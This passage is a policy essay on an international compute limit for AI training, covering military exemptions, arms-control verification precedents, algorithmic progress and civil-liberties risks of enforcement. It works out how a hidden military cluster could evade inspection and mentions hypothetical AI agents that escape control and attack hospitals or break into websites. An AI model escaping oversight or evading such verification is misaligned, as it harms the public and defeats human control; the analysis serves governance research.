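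The law mostly addresses reporting. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two, according to Fortune (2026). If Australia had had a 15-day deadline, counted from the day OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But such a deadline does little to shorten the weeks before anyone understands what has happened. The public may also be unable to tell whether a company met it. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when.

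Fortune found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Illinois has made audits mandatory, and auditors can at least look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong.

How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not the results. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents without learning that a warning from one team would fail to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could test that by triggering an alert unannounced and timing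 the response.

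## Whether governments would bind their own militaries

A government can force a company to let auditors into its data centre, but nobody can force a government to let auditors inspect its own armed forces. A global limit therefore depends on states choosing to restrict their military computing and finding a way to convince rivals that they have done so.

### What one exempt site could do

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many in FP8, the low-precision format that Scher and colleagues assume a cheat would use. At half their maximum speed, or 50 percent utilisation, 1,000 of these chips would need this long to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP:

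10^24 FLOP ÷ (1,000 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5) ≈ 1.01 million seconds ≈ 11.7 days

The table extends the same calculation to larger sites and a larger training run. The power figures leave out cooling.

| H100s at the site | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days |
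| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

These assumptions favour the cheat. With 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, 1,000 chips would need 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 10,000 would need about four, which is still faster than most diplomacy.

Crossing the limit once would not be a catastrophe, since many existing models took more computation than it allows, but a site nobody inspects could keep computing past it. In a year, 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a secret laboratory that found more efficient training methods would get more out of each operation. A site with 1,000 chips would be slow, and one with 100,000 would be hard to hide. The most worrying size is probably around 10,000 chips, because a large military base may already draw several megawatts for other reasons, which could help hide the site's power use.

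Some military sites already have the hardware. El Capitan, the supercomputer that simulates American nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, contains more than 40,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at this kind of arithmetic. On MIRI's assumptions, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A Chinese official would want some assurance that the processors were used only for weapons simulations, but any American president would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors check.

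### Equal limits and unequal checks

MIRI's draft does not exempt militaries from the limits, since each state promises not to carry out forbidden training itself. The draft's list of possible exemptions also omits defence, although the Director-General could add other work they considered safe.

The draft is more lenient about inspection. Article VII lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign inspectors. The methods depend on how likely a site is to do AI work and how much it matters for national security. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that their computers may have nothing to do with AI. They admit that other states might see the difference in treatment as unfair, which could weaken the agreement.

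The security of remote monitoring may be a bigger problem than unfairness. Scher and colleagues also write that today's remote monitoring probably has flaws that a chip owner could exploit, so for now inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. Military data centres belong to states, which have skilled hackers and hardware engineers. MIRI's proposal would therefore depend most on automated monitoring at military sites, where the owners are best able to defeat it.

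The draft requires owners to switch off chips that nobody can verify, and it makes no exception for militaries. Strictly applied, this rule would close any military cluster that could not be monitored well enough. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and it is hard to imagine the United States shutting down El Capitan because Chinese inspectors asked for more access. The rule would still apply to militaries, but rivals would have no reliable way to confirm compliance.

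The rules would also restrict ordinary military work. If the US Air Force wanted to train a model on its own satellite images using more than 10^22 FLOP, it would need approval from a Chinese inspector at the site, and the technical body's staff would be entitled to supervised access to all the training data. The draft would require every access to classified data to be logged, but an air force might reasonably decide that this was too little protection. It could then give up the model, or it could damage the agreement by splitting the work into smaller runs or training in secret.

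Barnett warns that a government expecting a restriction might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capacity. Others may refuse to let anyone count the chips in sensitive military data centres. He thinks states could reverse such hiding more easily than they could the spread of chips to many small owners, but only with a great deal of political will.

Even an honest state would find it hard to prove that it has no secret project. Barnett sees the same problem with classified research, since a government that keeps inspectors out of a military data centre will probably keep them out of a secret laboratory. He suggests checking such sites from outside, using satellite images, studies of the power supply and records of where chips went. These methods could show that a building uses too little electricity to hold 10,000 chips. They would be much less helpful at a site like El Capitan,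 which is already known to contain the processors.

Researchers may be harder to hide than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. If fifty of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb partly because their nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. But Barnett points out that this safeguard would weaken if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

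### What militaries have accepted before

Scher and colleagues cite an arms control precedent for nearly every article of their draft, but they note that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Most of these treaties have been hardest to apply at military sites.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has 191 parties. It recognises five of them, which had tested a bomb before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states, and requires them only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other parties must accept international inspection of all their nuclear material for peaceful use, while the five choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. Even states without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as fuelling submarines. The treaty is the clearest evidence that nearly every country will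 accept a limit that exempts the strongest militaries, but it provides little evidence about whether the countries with those militaries would accept a limit on themselves.

A government that is cheating on the treaty can also try to keep inspectors out by calling a site military, as North Korea did. In 1993, after other governments had supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two sites there. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme, refused access and announced that it would leave the treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

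The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons for all its members but included no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then greatly expanded its own secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

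Distrust helped to keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Visits might have ended that belief years earlier. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to open sites to one another, but Russia never admitted foreigners to its main military laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical warning against a ban that relies on declarations, and against assuming that a programme involving many people can't be kept secret.

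The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, did much better. Its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, including the American and Russian armies' enormous ones, while inspectors watched. Any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Under "managed access", the host may cover equipment, lock away papers and let inspectors choose only some of the rooms to enter, as long as it tries to address their concerns in another way. Scher and colleagues based their own challenge inspections on this procedure.

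In nearly three decades, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one would risk revealing its intelligence sources, provoking a request in return and finding nothing. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody has tested whether a major power would open a secret base. There is reason to doubt that the United States would, because the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Scher and colleagues cite the same law as evidence that states will make their private companies comply.

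Supporters of inspection have stronger evidence in the American and Soviet nuclear treaties. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two militaries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but they could not go inside the plants. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of starting to test a banned missile in the late 2000s, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing suggests that a limit meant to last for decades needs inspections that last as long, though it does not prove that inspectors would have prevented a breach.

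The START treaties, which limited long-range weapons, gave inspectors more access to military sites. Inspectors visited bomber, submarine and missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles, while covers hid the warheads' design. Each side could check the number of warheads without learning how they worked, which is close to what a compute restriction needs. Despite its good record, the arrangement broke down during the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

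Rivals have also worked out inspection methods together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they agreed on how to measure them. A similar trial at a military supercomputer would be far more informative than one at a commercial data centre.

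MIRI's inspection rules are weaker than these precedents in one important way.

| Agreement | How an inspection starts | How others can stop it | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | One side chooses a declared base | The treaty gives nobody a vote | 18 for each side |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member requests a challenge inspection | Three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours | None |
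| MIRI's draft | A member presents credible information | Either the United States or China votes against it | 20 in each country |

Because of the yearly limit, inspectors would need good intelligence about where to go. Suppose a country had 100 military sites that could each hold 1,000 chips, and inspectors visited 20 a year at random. Their chance of visiting a particular site during a 12-day training run would be about 0.7 percent.

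### How chips differ from warheads

Under START, each side kept thousands of warheads, so the balance would hardly have changed if inspectors had missed a few hidden ones. MIRI says that nobody may build superintelligence even once, a standard that leaves inspectors almost no room for error.

A forbidden training run is also much harder to detect than a missile or uranium. A missile has a recognisable shape, and uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later. A chip looks the same whether it is breaking codes, forecasting the weather or training a model, and an operator can erase the records before an inspector gets in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host country can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into the suspected area. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could perform almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and someone could carry the finished model out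 on a portable drive.

Militaries also have many harmless uses for AI chips. An army that gave up large clusters would lose tools for logistics, intelligence and weapons design, whereas one that gives up nerve gas loses a single weapon. MIRI's proposal addresses this by limiting training rather than the chips themselves, but inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, which is what a military most wants to keep secret.

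In other respects chips are easier to control than warheads. They typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, while a warhead's plutonium core lasts for decades. If inspectors tracked all new production, a secret stockpile would slowly lose its value. Even a classified programme probably bought its chips from a traceable supplier. The worst period would therefore be the first few years of an agreement, when hidden chips would still be useful and governments would not yet trust one another's declarations.

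### Military exclusions in existing AI rules

Existing rules give little sign that governments want to bind their militaries. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies, though a developer that later sells such a system for civilian use must comply with the Act. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it gives the model's provider extra duties. A model that an army built only for itself would very probably be exempt from these duties.

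The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention concerns human rights, so its drafters had less reason than MIRI to care how much computing power militaries have. But the governments that negotiated it were mostly friendly democracies, and even they did not accept common AI rules for their armed forces.

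The promises the United States and China have made about military AI concern how people use it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2021 China asked other states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, while its own defence strategy called for more "intelligentised" forces. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA has since reported that Trump and Xi agreed on human control of military "SI", the American government's abbreviation for superintelligence.

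These promises cover who gives the order to fire and don't limit what engineers may build, so a military could keep all of them while training the largest AI model in the world. They are also easy to make, since neither government wants a machine to start a war by itself. Neither government has announced a cap on its own military's computing power.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

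The Super Intelligence Dialogue came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that it was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and trade. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

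In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the US-China AI dialogue had begun, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Military models might never be released, so such sharing might not cover them. Bessent did not mention limits on computing power or inspections.

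Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect little more. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

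An incident channel would be a small test of military openness. Suppose an agent that the Chinese army was testing escaped and began attacking American hospitals. A warning from China could prevent a war, but it would also reveal that the army had such an agent and had lost control of it. Triolo says that the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The record is not encouraging, because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

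The dialogue could become more useful if the governments wanted it to. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. IFP also wants Congress to secure enough electricity for the United States to keep its lead in AI, so it is proposing that the country prepare for a limit while still competing. That is probably the most either government would consider now. The technical work would take time in any case. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checks on data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

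MIRI's staged plan would move from hotlines to confidential yearly reports, in which the United States and China would describe their most consequential AI systems, including the location and size of the data centres. Nothing announced yet goes that far, even for civilian sites.

### If leaders believed it would kill them too

The best argument that states would bind their own militaries is that leaders who feared superintelligence would not want a secret project to build it. MIRI usually gives this answer to the worry about secret projects. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat "illusory" for the same reason, and they expect leaders who understood the danger to act.

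Fear of nuclear war has led governments to limit their own weapons before. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. But both countries kept most of their warheads, because a nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly when the enemy uses it, and each side thought its own weapons prevented that. MIRI claims that superintelligence would be deadly to its owner, so the better comparison is with weapons that harm the people who make them.

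Fallout from nuclear tests in the open air landed on the testing countries' own citizens as well as on everyone else. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop these tests. Other countries could detect them from a distance, so nobody had to let inspectors in. The treaty did not ban underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect, and the militaries carried out hundreds more of those. The tests they gave up were harmful at home and easy to detect from abroad. Training a superintelligence might also be harmful at home, but a military site of 10,000 chips would probably not be easy to detect from abroad.

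The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse precedent for MIRI's argument. Germs can easily infect people in the country that grows them, as they did in Sverdlovsk, yet the programme continued for more than a decade after that. Its leaders evidently thought that better precautions would be enough to prevent another accident. A general in charge of a secret AI project could think the same, particularly if his engineers told him that their model was under control.

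The heads of AI companies offer more recent evidence. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Altman as calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both run companies trying to build very powerful AI. Musk has also warned of the danger, and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. So people can believe that a technology might kill everyone and still build it if they expect somebody else to do so anyway. An agreement could change that expectation, but only if its members believed that it also applied to military sites they could not see.

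National leaders may not even be close to that worried. An essay in Lawfare reports that participants in the AI race expect the winner to rule the world, and that coming second could mean annihilation if a war broke out. The essay argues that the race is misguided, but a president who accepted that description of the stakes would see stopping as the deadly choice. Trump has described beating China as the priority in AI, and his enthusiasm for the word "superintelligence" doesn't seem to come from fear of the technology.

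China's view is harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that China would have a strong incentive to accept a slowdown if the United States accepted the same limits and audits. A country that is behind has something to gain from stopping the leader. But McGuire notes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes a freeze less attractive. Either calculation could change with the next generation of models, so an agreement based on either one might not last for decades.

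The first confidential exchange of data-centre locations, if Washington and Beijing ever get that far, would be an early test of whether their leaders have come to fear superintelligence. Speeches will not settle the question, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones. In the exchange, each government could leave its military sites off the list without breaking any promise it has made so far. If one of them included a site like El Capitan and invited the other's scientists to try out their instruments there, it would be accepting a real military disadvantage before any treaty required it to.

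## Whether enforcement powers would stay within their purpose

Even a government that kept foreign inspectors off its military bases would gain a good deal of power over its own citizens. Scher and colleagues expect officials to enforce MIRI's draft with a mix of existing and new powers. Some of these powers concern machines, but others could affect anyone who teaches machine learning.

### Whom the powers would reach

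| Power in MIRI's draft | What officials could do | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Record each chip's location, type and serial number, and approve transfers with 14 days' notice | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents; officials would also watch smaller sales |
| Compulsory relocation | Move small clusters into monitored data centres | Universities, start-ups and other small owners |
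| Review of training data | See all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP | Developers, and people whose medical or bank records are in the data |
| Interviews and employment monitoring | Question researchers, follow where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations | People who have worked on restricted topics or work close to them |
| Research ban | Forbid certain research, and also funding, teaching, supervising or publishing it | Researchers, chip designers, lecturers, publishers and funders |
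| Penalties | Punish violations, severely if necessary | Anyone who does restricted research, and the organisations behind it |

The powers over machines are easier to accept. Owners whose chips were moved would still own them and could use them over a network, as customers of cloud companies already use theirs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, which lets a government take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. A university with 40 chips would lose some convenience and privacy.

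It is harder to say how far the powers over people would extend. Officials might start with the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the main hardware companies. Millions more know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues would rather monitor chip companies than their employees, but the draft's ban on designing more efficient chips would still apply to the employees.

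The draft divides restricted research into controlled work, which officials monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may do. It does not restrict research for a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, unless the work makes AI more capable in general. This distinction is sensible but would be hard to apply. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. An official reading their plans might well have treated the work as exempt.

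The technical body can also change which research is prohibited, and its Director-General can make such changes immediately for thirty days. A lecturer could plan a course in August and find in October that teaching it was illegal. Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest in a footnote that states could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. When penalties are severe and the rules can change, careful people will probably avoid permitted research too.

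### How fast the 16-chip limit would shrink

MIRI wants the research ban because better training methods would make small clusters more powerful. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year, the limit has to fall with it:

unmonitored chips allowed after t years = 16 ÷ (yearly improvement)^t

The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months (95 percent interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or an improvement of about 2.7 times a year.

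Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6 times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure might be 60, the highest of these estimates.

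| Yearly improvement | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until the limit is a single H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 10 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 years |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 14 months |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 0.3 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 8 months |

The best gaming graphics cards of 2025 have between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. The limit would cover a single gaming computer in three to four years if it fell threefold a year, and in under two years if it fell tenfold a year. That computer could then do what 16 H100s could do when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues consider that an acceptable risk, but far more people own a gaming computer than own 16 H100s.

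These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds training data and model size fixed, so he leaves out most of the gains from better data. MIRI's figure measures how cheaply a developer can reach a level that another has already reached, often with help from the earlier model. A global ban would leave developers without a more advanced model to learn from, so 60 times is probably much too high for the systems MIRI fears most.

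A compute limit might also slow the algorithmic progress that threatens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some improvements save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In Epoch AI's experiments, for example, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The owner of 16 chips would gain less from such a discovery than a large company would. Researchers would also make fewer of these discoveries under a limit, because a good idea can look unimpressive until somebody tries it in a large run. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if the limit lasted, researchers might get better at using small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

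Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would reduce the safe limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps before any official knew about it.

Governments could lower the limit until they were monitoring ordinary computers, or they could stop the research. MIRI chooses to stop the research, since it rejects monitoring consumer computers. Governments could also leave the limit at 16 and accept that it would protect them less each year. After three years of threefold annual improvement, 16 chips would do the work that 432 did at the start. At the tenfold rate, they would do the work of 16,000. That might be tolerable for a pause of a year or two, but would make little sense for the decades MIRI has in mind.

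The research ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms. Ho thinks better data, including text that one model writes to train another, may explain most of the recent progress. MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running, so anybody could use them to produce such text. The draft's definition of training methods already includes selecting and generating data. Enforcers would therefore also have to watch companies that prepare data, and Ho mentions one with revenue of more than $1 billion.

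Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. If research continued despite the ban, governments would again have to decide whether to restrict ordinary computers, and they would already have powers over researchers.

### Secrets that anyone could discover

The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as it existed, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the government. In 1979 officials used the Act to try to stop The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the article appeared in November. Scher and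 colleagues note that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

Officials applied the law only to the subject it covered, but they silenced a journalist for half a year without protecting the secret. A ban on AI research would run into this problem more often, because far more people can test an idea about training AI than can build a hydrogen bomb.

Controls on scientists have also been applied unfairly. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing about his loyalty. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the US energy secretary cancelled that decision because the hearing had been biased and unfair.

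Encryption is a closer parallel, because it is also software. Until 1996, American export law treated strong encryption as a military item. Scher and colleagues report that officials have also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography-related patents. Phil Zimmermann spent three years under criminal investigation because PGP, his free encryption program, had spread abroad over the internet. Companies sold foreigners products with deliberately weakened encryption. The export rule was meant to help American spies, but it also left Americans less secure. In 2015, almost two decades later, researchers discovered that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the old, weak keys.

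### Information collected for one purpose and used for another

A chip register or a file of interviews could be useful to officials who have nothing to do with AI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how this happens. Since 2008 it has let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Many of those foreigners write to Americans, so Americans' messages are collected too, and the FBI can search the part of the collection it receives.

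FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to a surveillance court opinion released in 2023. They looked up people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder and, in a single batch, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government auditors found many of these violations, and the FBI then changed its software and rules. Its searches for Americans fell from almost three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Oversight worked, but only after years of misuse. In 2024 Congress extended the law for two years and widened the range of companies that must assist, reportedly to include data centres.

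International inspectors have had similar trouble. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) destroyed more of Iraq's banned weapons than the bombing had. It had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that governments had pressed for information unrelated to disarmament, such as Saddam Hussein's movements.

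Iraq had obstructed the inspectors long before these reports, but the spying gave it a better excuse. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. Their replacements worked directly for the UN, a sensible reform. By contrast, the technical body in MIRI's draft relies on national intelligence services and must pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments.

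The claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 show the danger of false accusations. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme, even though inspectors were back in the country. On 7 March the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were fakes and that his staff had found no revived programme. The invasion began thirteen days later. No stockpiles were found, and an American commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

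Those agencies were studying factories and missiles, which are easier to identify than a forbidden training run. MIRI's draft lets a state attack on "credible evidence". That state judges the evidence itself, so sincere but mistaken officials could do as much damage as dishonest ones.

### The order against Fable 5

Scher and colleagues list export law among the existing powers the United States could use to contain AI research. They mention the "deemed exports" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as exporting it, even inside the country. The action against Anthropic in June 2026 was an early test of such powers on a leading AI model. Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise the action as government by informal negotiation.

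According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The company, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, says that the order included no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It says it reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

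*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found the weakness and that the two sides talked regularly after the ban. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In effect, officials had used export law to license a commercial product. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Sam Altman did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

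In the government's defence, it acted on a specific worry about a powerful model, and the ban lasted only 18 days. There is no good evidence that it was punishing a critic or favouring a competitor, but outsiders had little chance to check because the negotiations were private. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and notes that AI companies may now need to establish their users' nationality. That would create another database about people who had done nothing wrong.

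Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. MIRI's draft leaves such procedures to each country. Officials enforcing it in a hurry would probably start with the laws they already had.

### Powers that stayed narrow

Other inspection programs have run for decades without being diverted to other purposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. There is no well-known case of either group using its access to monitor workers' politics. The inspectors check equipment and carcasses against published standards, and little of what they learn would interest the police.

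The IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Its staff face criminal penalties for leaking what they learn. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members have declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical companies, which must declare their use of certain substances. The companies tolerate this because the inspectors look for a short list of chemicals and have no general right to read their files.

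Counting chips and metering a building's electricity resemble these inspections, but interviewing researchers and reading training data do not. Powers over objects seem easier to confine than powers over people, but UNSCOM inspected objects too, and its access was still valuable to spies. A data centre is full of commercial and military secrets, so it would tempt spies more than a slaughterhouse does. Governments could reduce the temptation by giving inspectors only the readings they needed.

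### Which safeguards would hold

MIRI proposes narrow powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards, and governments could also use courts and expiry dates. Most of these safeguards depend on institutions that an authoritarian state lacks.

| Safeguard | In a democracy | In an authoritarian state | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow statutes | Useful if courts publish their interpretations | Weak, since the rulers interpret them | Weak, since legislators can change them in days |
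| Courts | Strong but slow | Weak against the rulers | Often defer to the government |
| Expiry dates | Force a debate, which usually ends in renewal | A formality | Useful afterwards, for ending powers granted in a panic |
| Published reports | Good at exposing past misuse | Useful only if outsiders can write them | Partly survive, though governments keep more secret |
| Multilateral control | A modest extra check | Perhaps the only outside check | Can survive if only one government panics |

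Narrow wording did not stop the US government from collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that records of nearly all Americans' calls were relevant. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed the bulk collection. Officials could stretch a phrase like research "adjacent" to superintelligence at least as far. A limit of 16 chips is harder to misread, although the Director-General can change the number.

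In an emergency, a government can remove legal protections altogether. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of American census records. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and Congress did not apologise until 1988. A chip register would be much less sensitive than a census, but a frightened government could still misuse a list of people able to build advanced AI.

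Courts have done better when they had time. Their rulings that computer code is a form of speech helped end most controls on encryption. MIRI's draft could make the courts' work harder, because Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the secrecy rules of intelligence-sharing agreements. Under those rules, an agency needs a foreign partner's permission to share what that partner has told it, potentially even with oversight bodies. An American researcher accused based on Chinese information might never be able to challenge that information.

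Expiry dates have a mixed record of ending surveillance powers. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite the misuse, but it let the power to demand business records lapse in 2020. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, since a state could wait for a known end date and then start training. It provides for a review conference every three years, but the United States and China must agree on any amendment, so either can prevent the rules from being relaxed. A country could still put an expiry date on its own powers over researchers while the international limit remained. The Director-General's emergency changes expire after thirty days, but the draft does not forbid making the same change again immediately afterwards.

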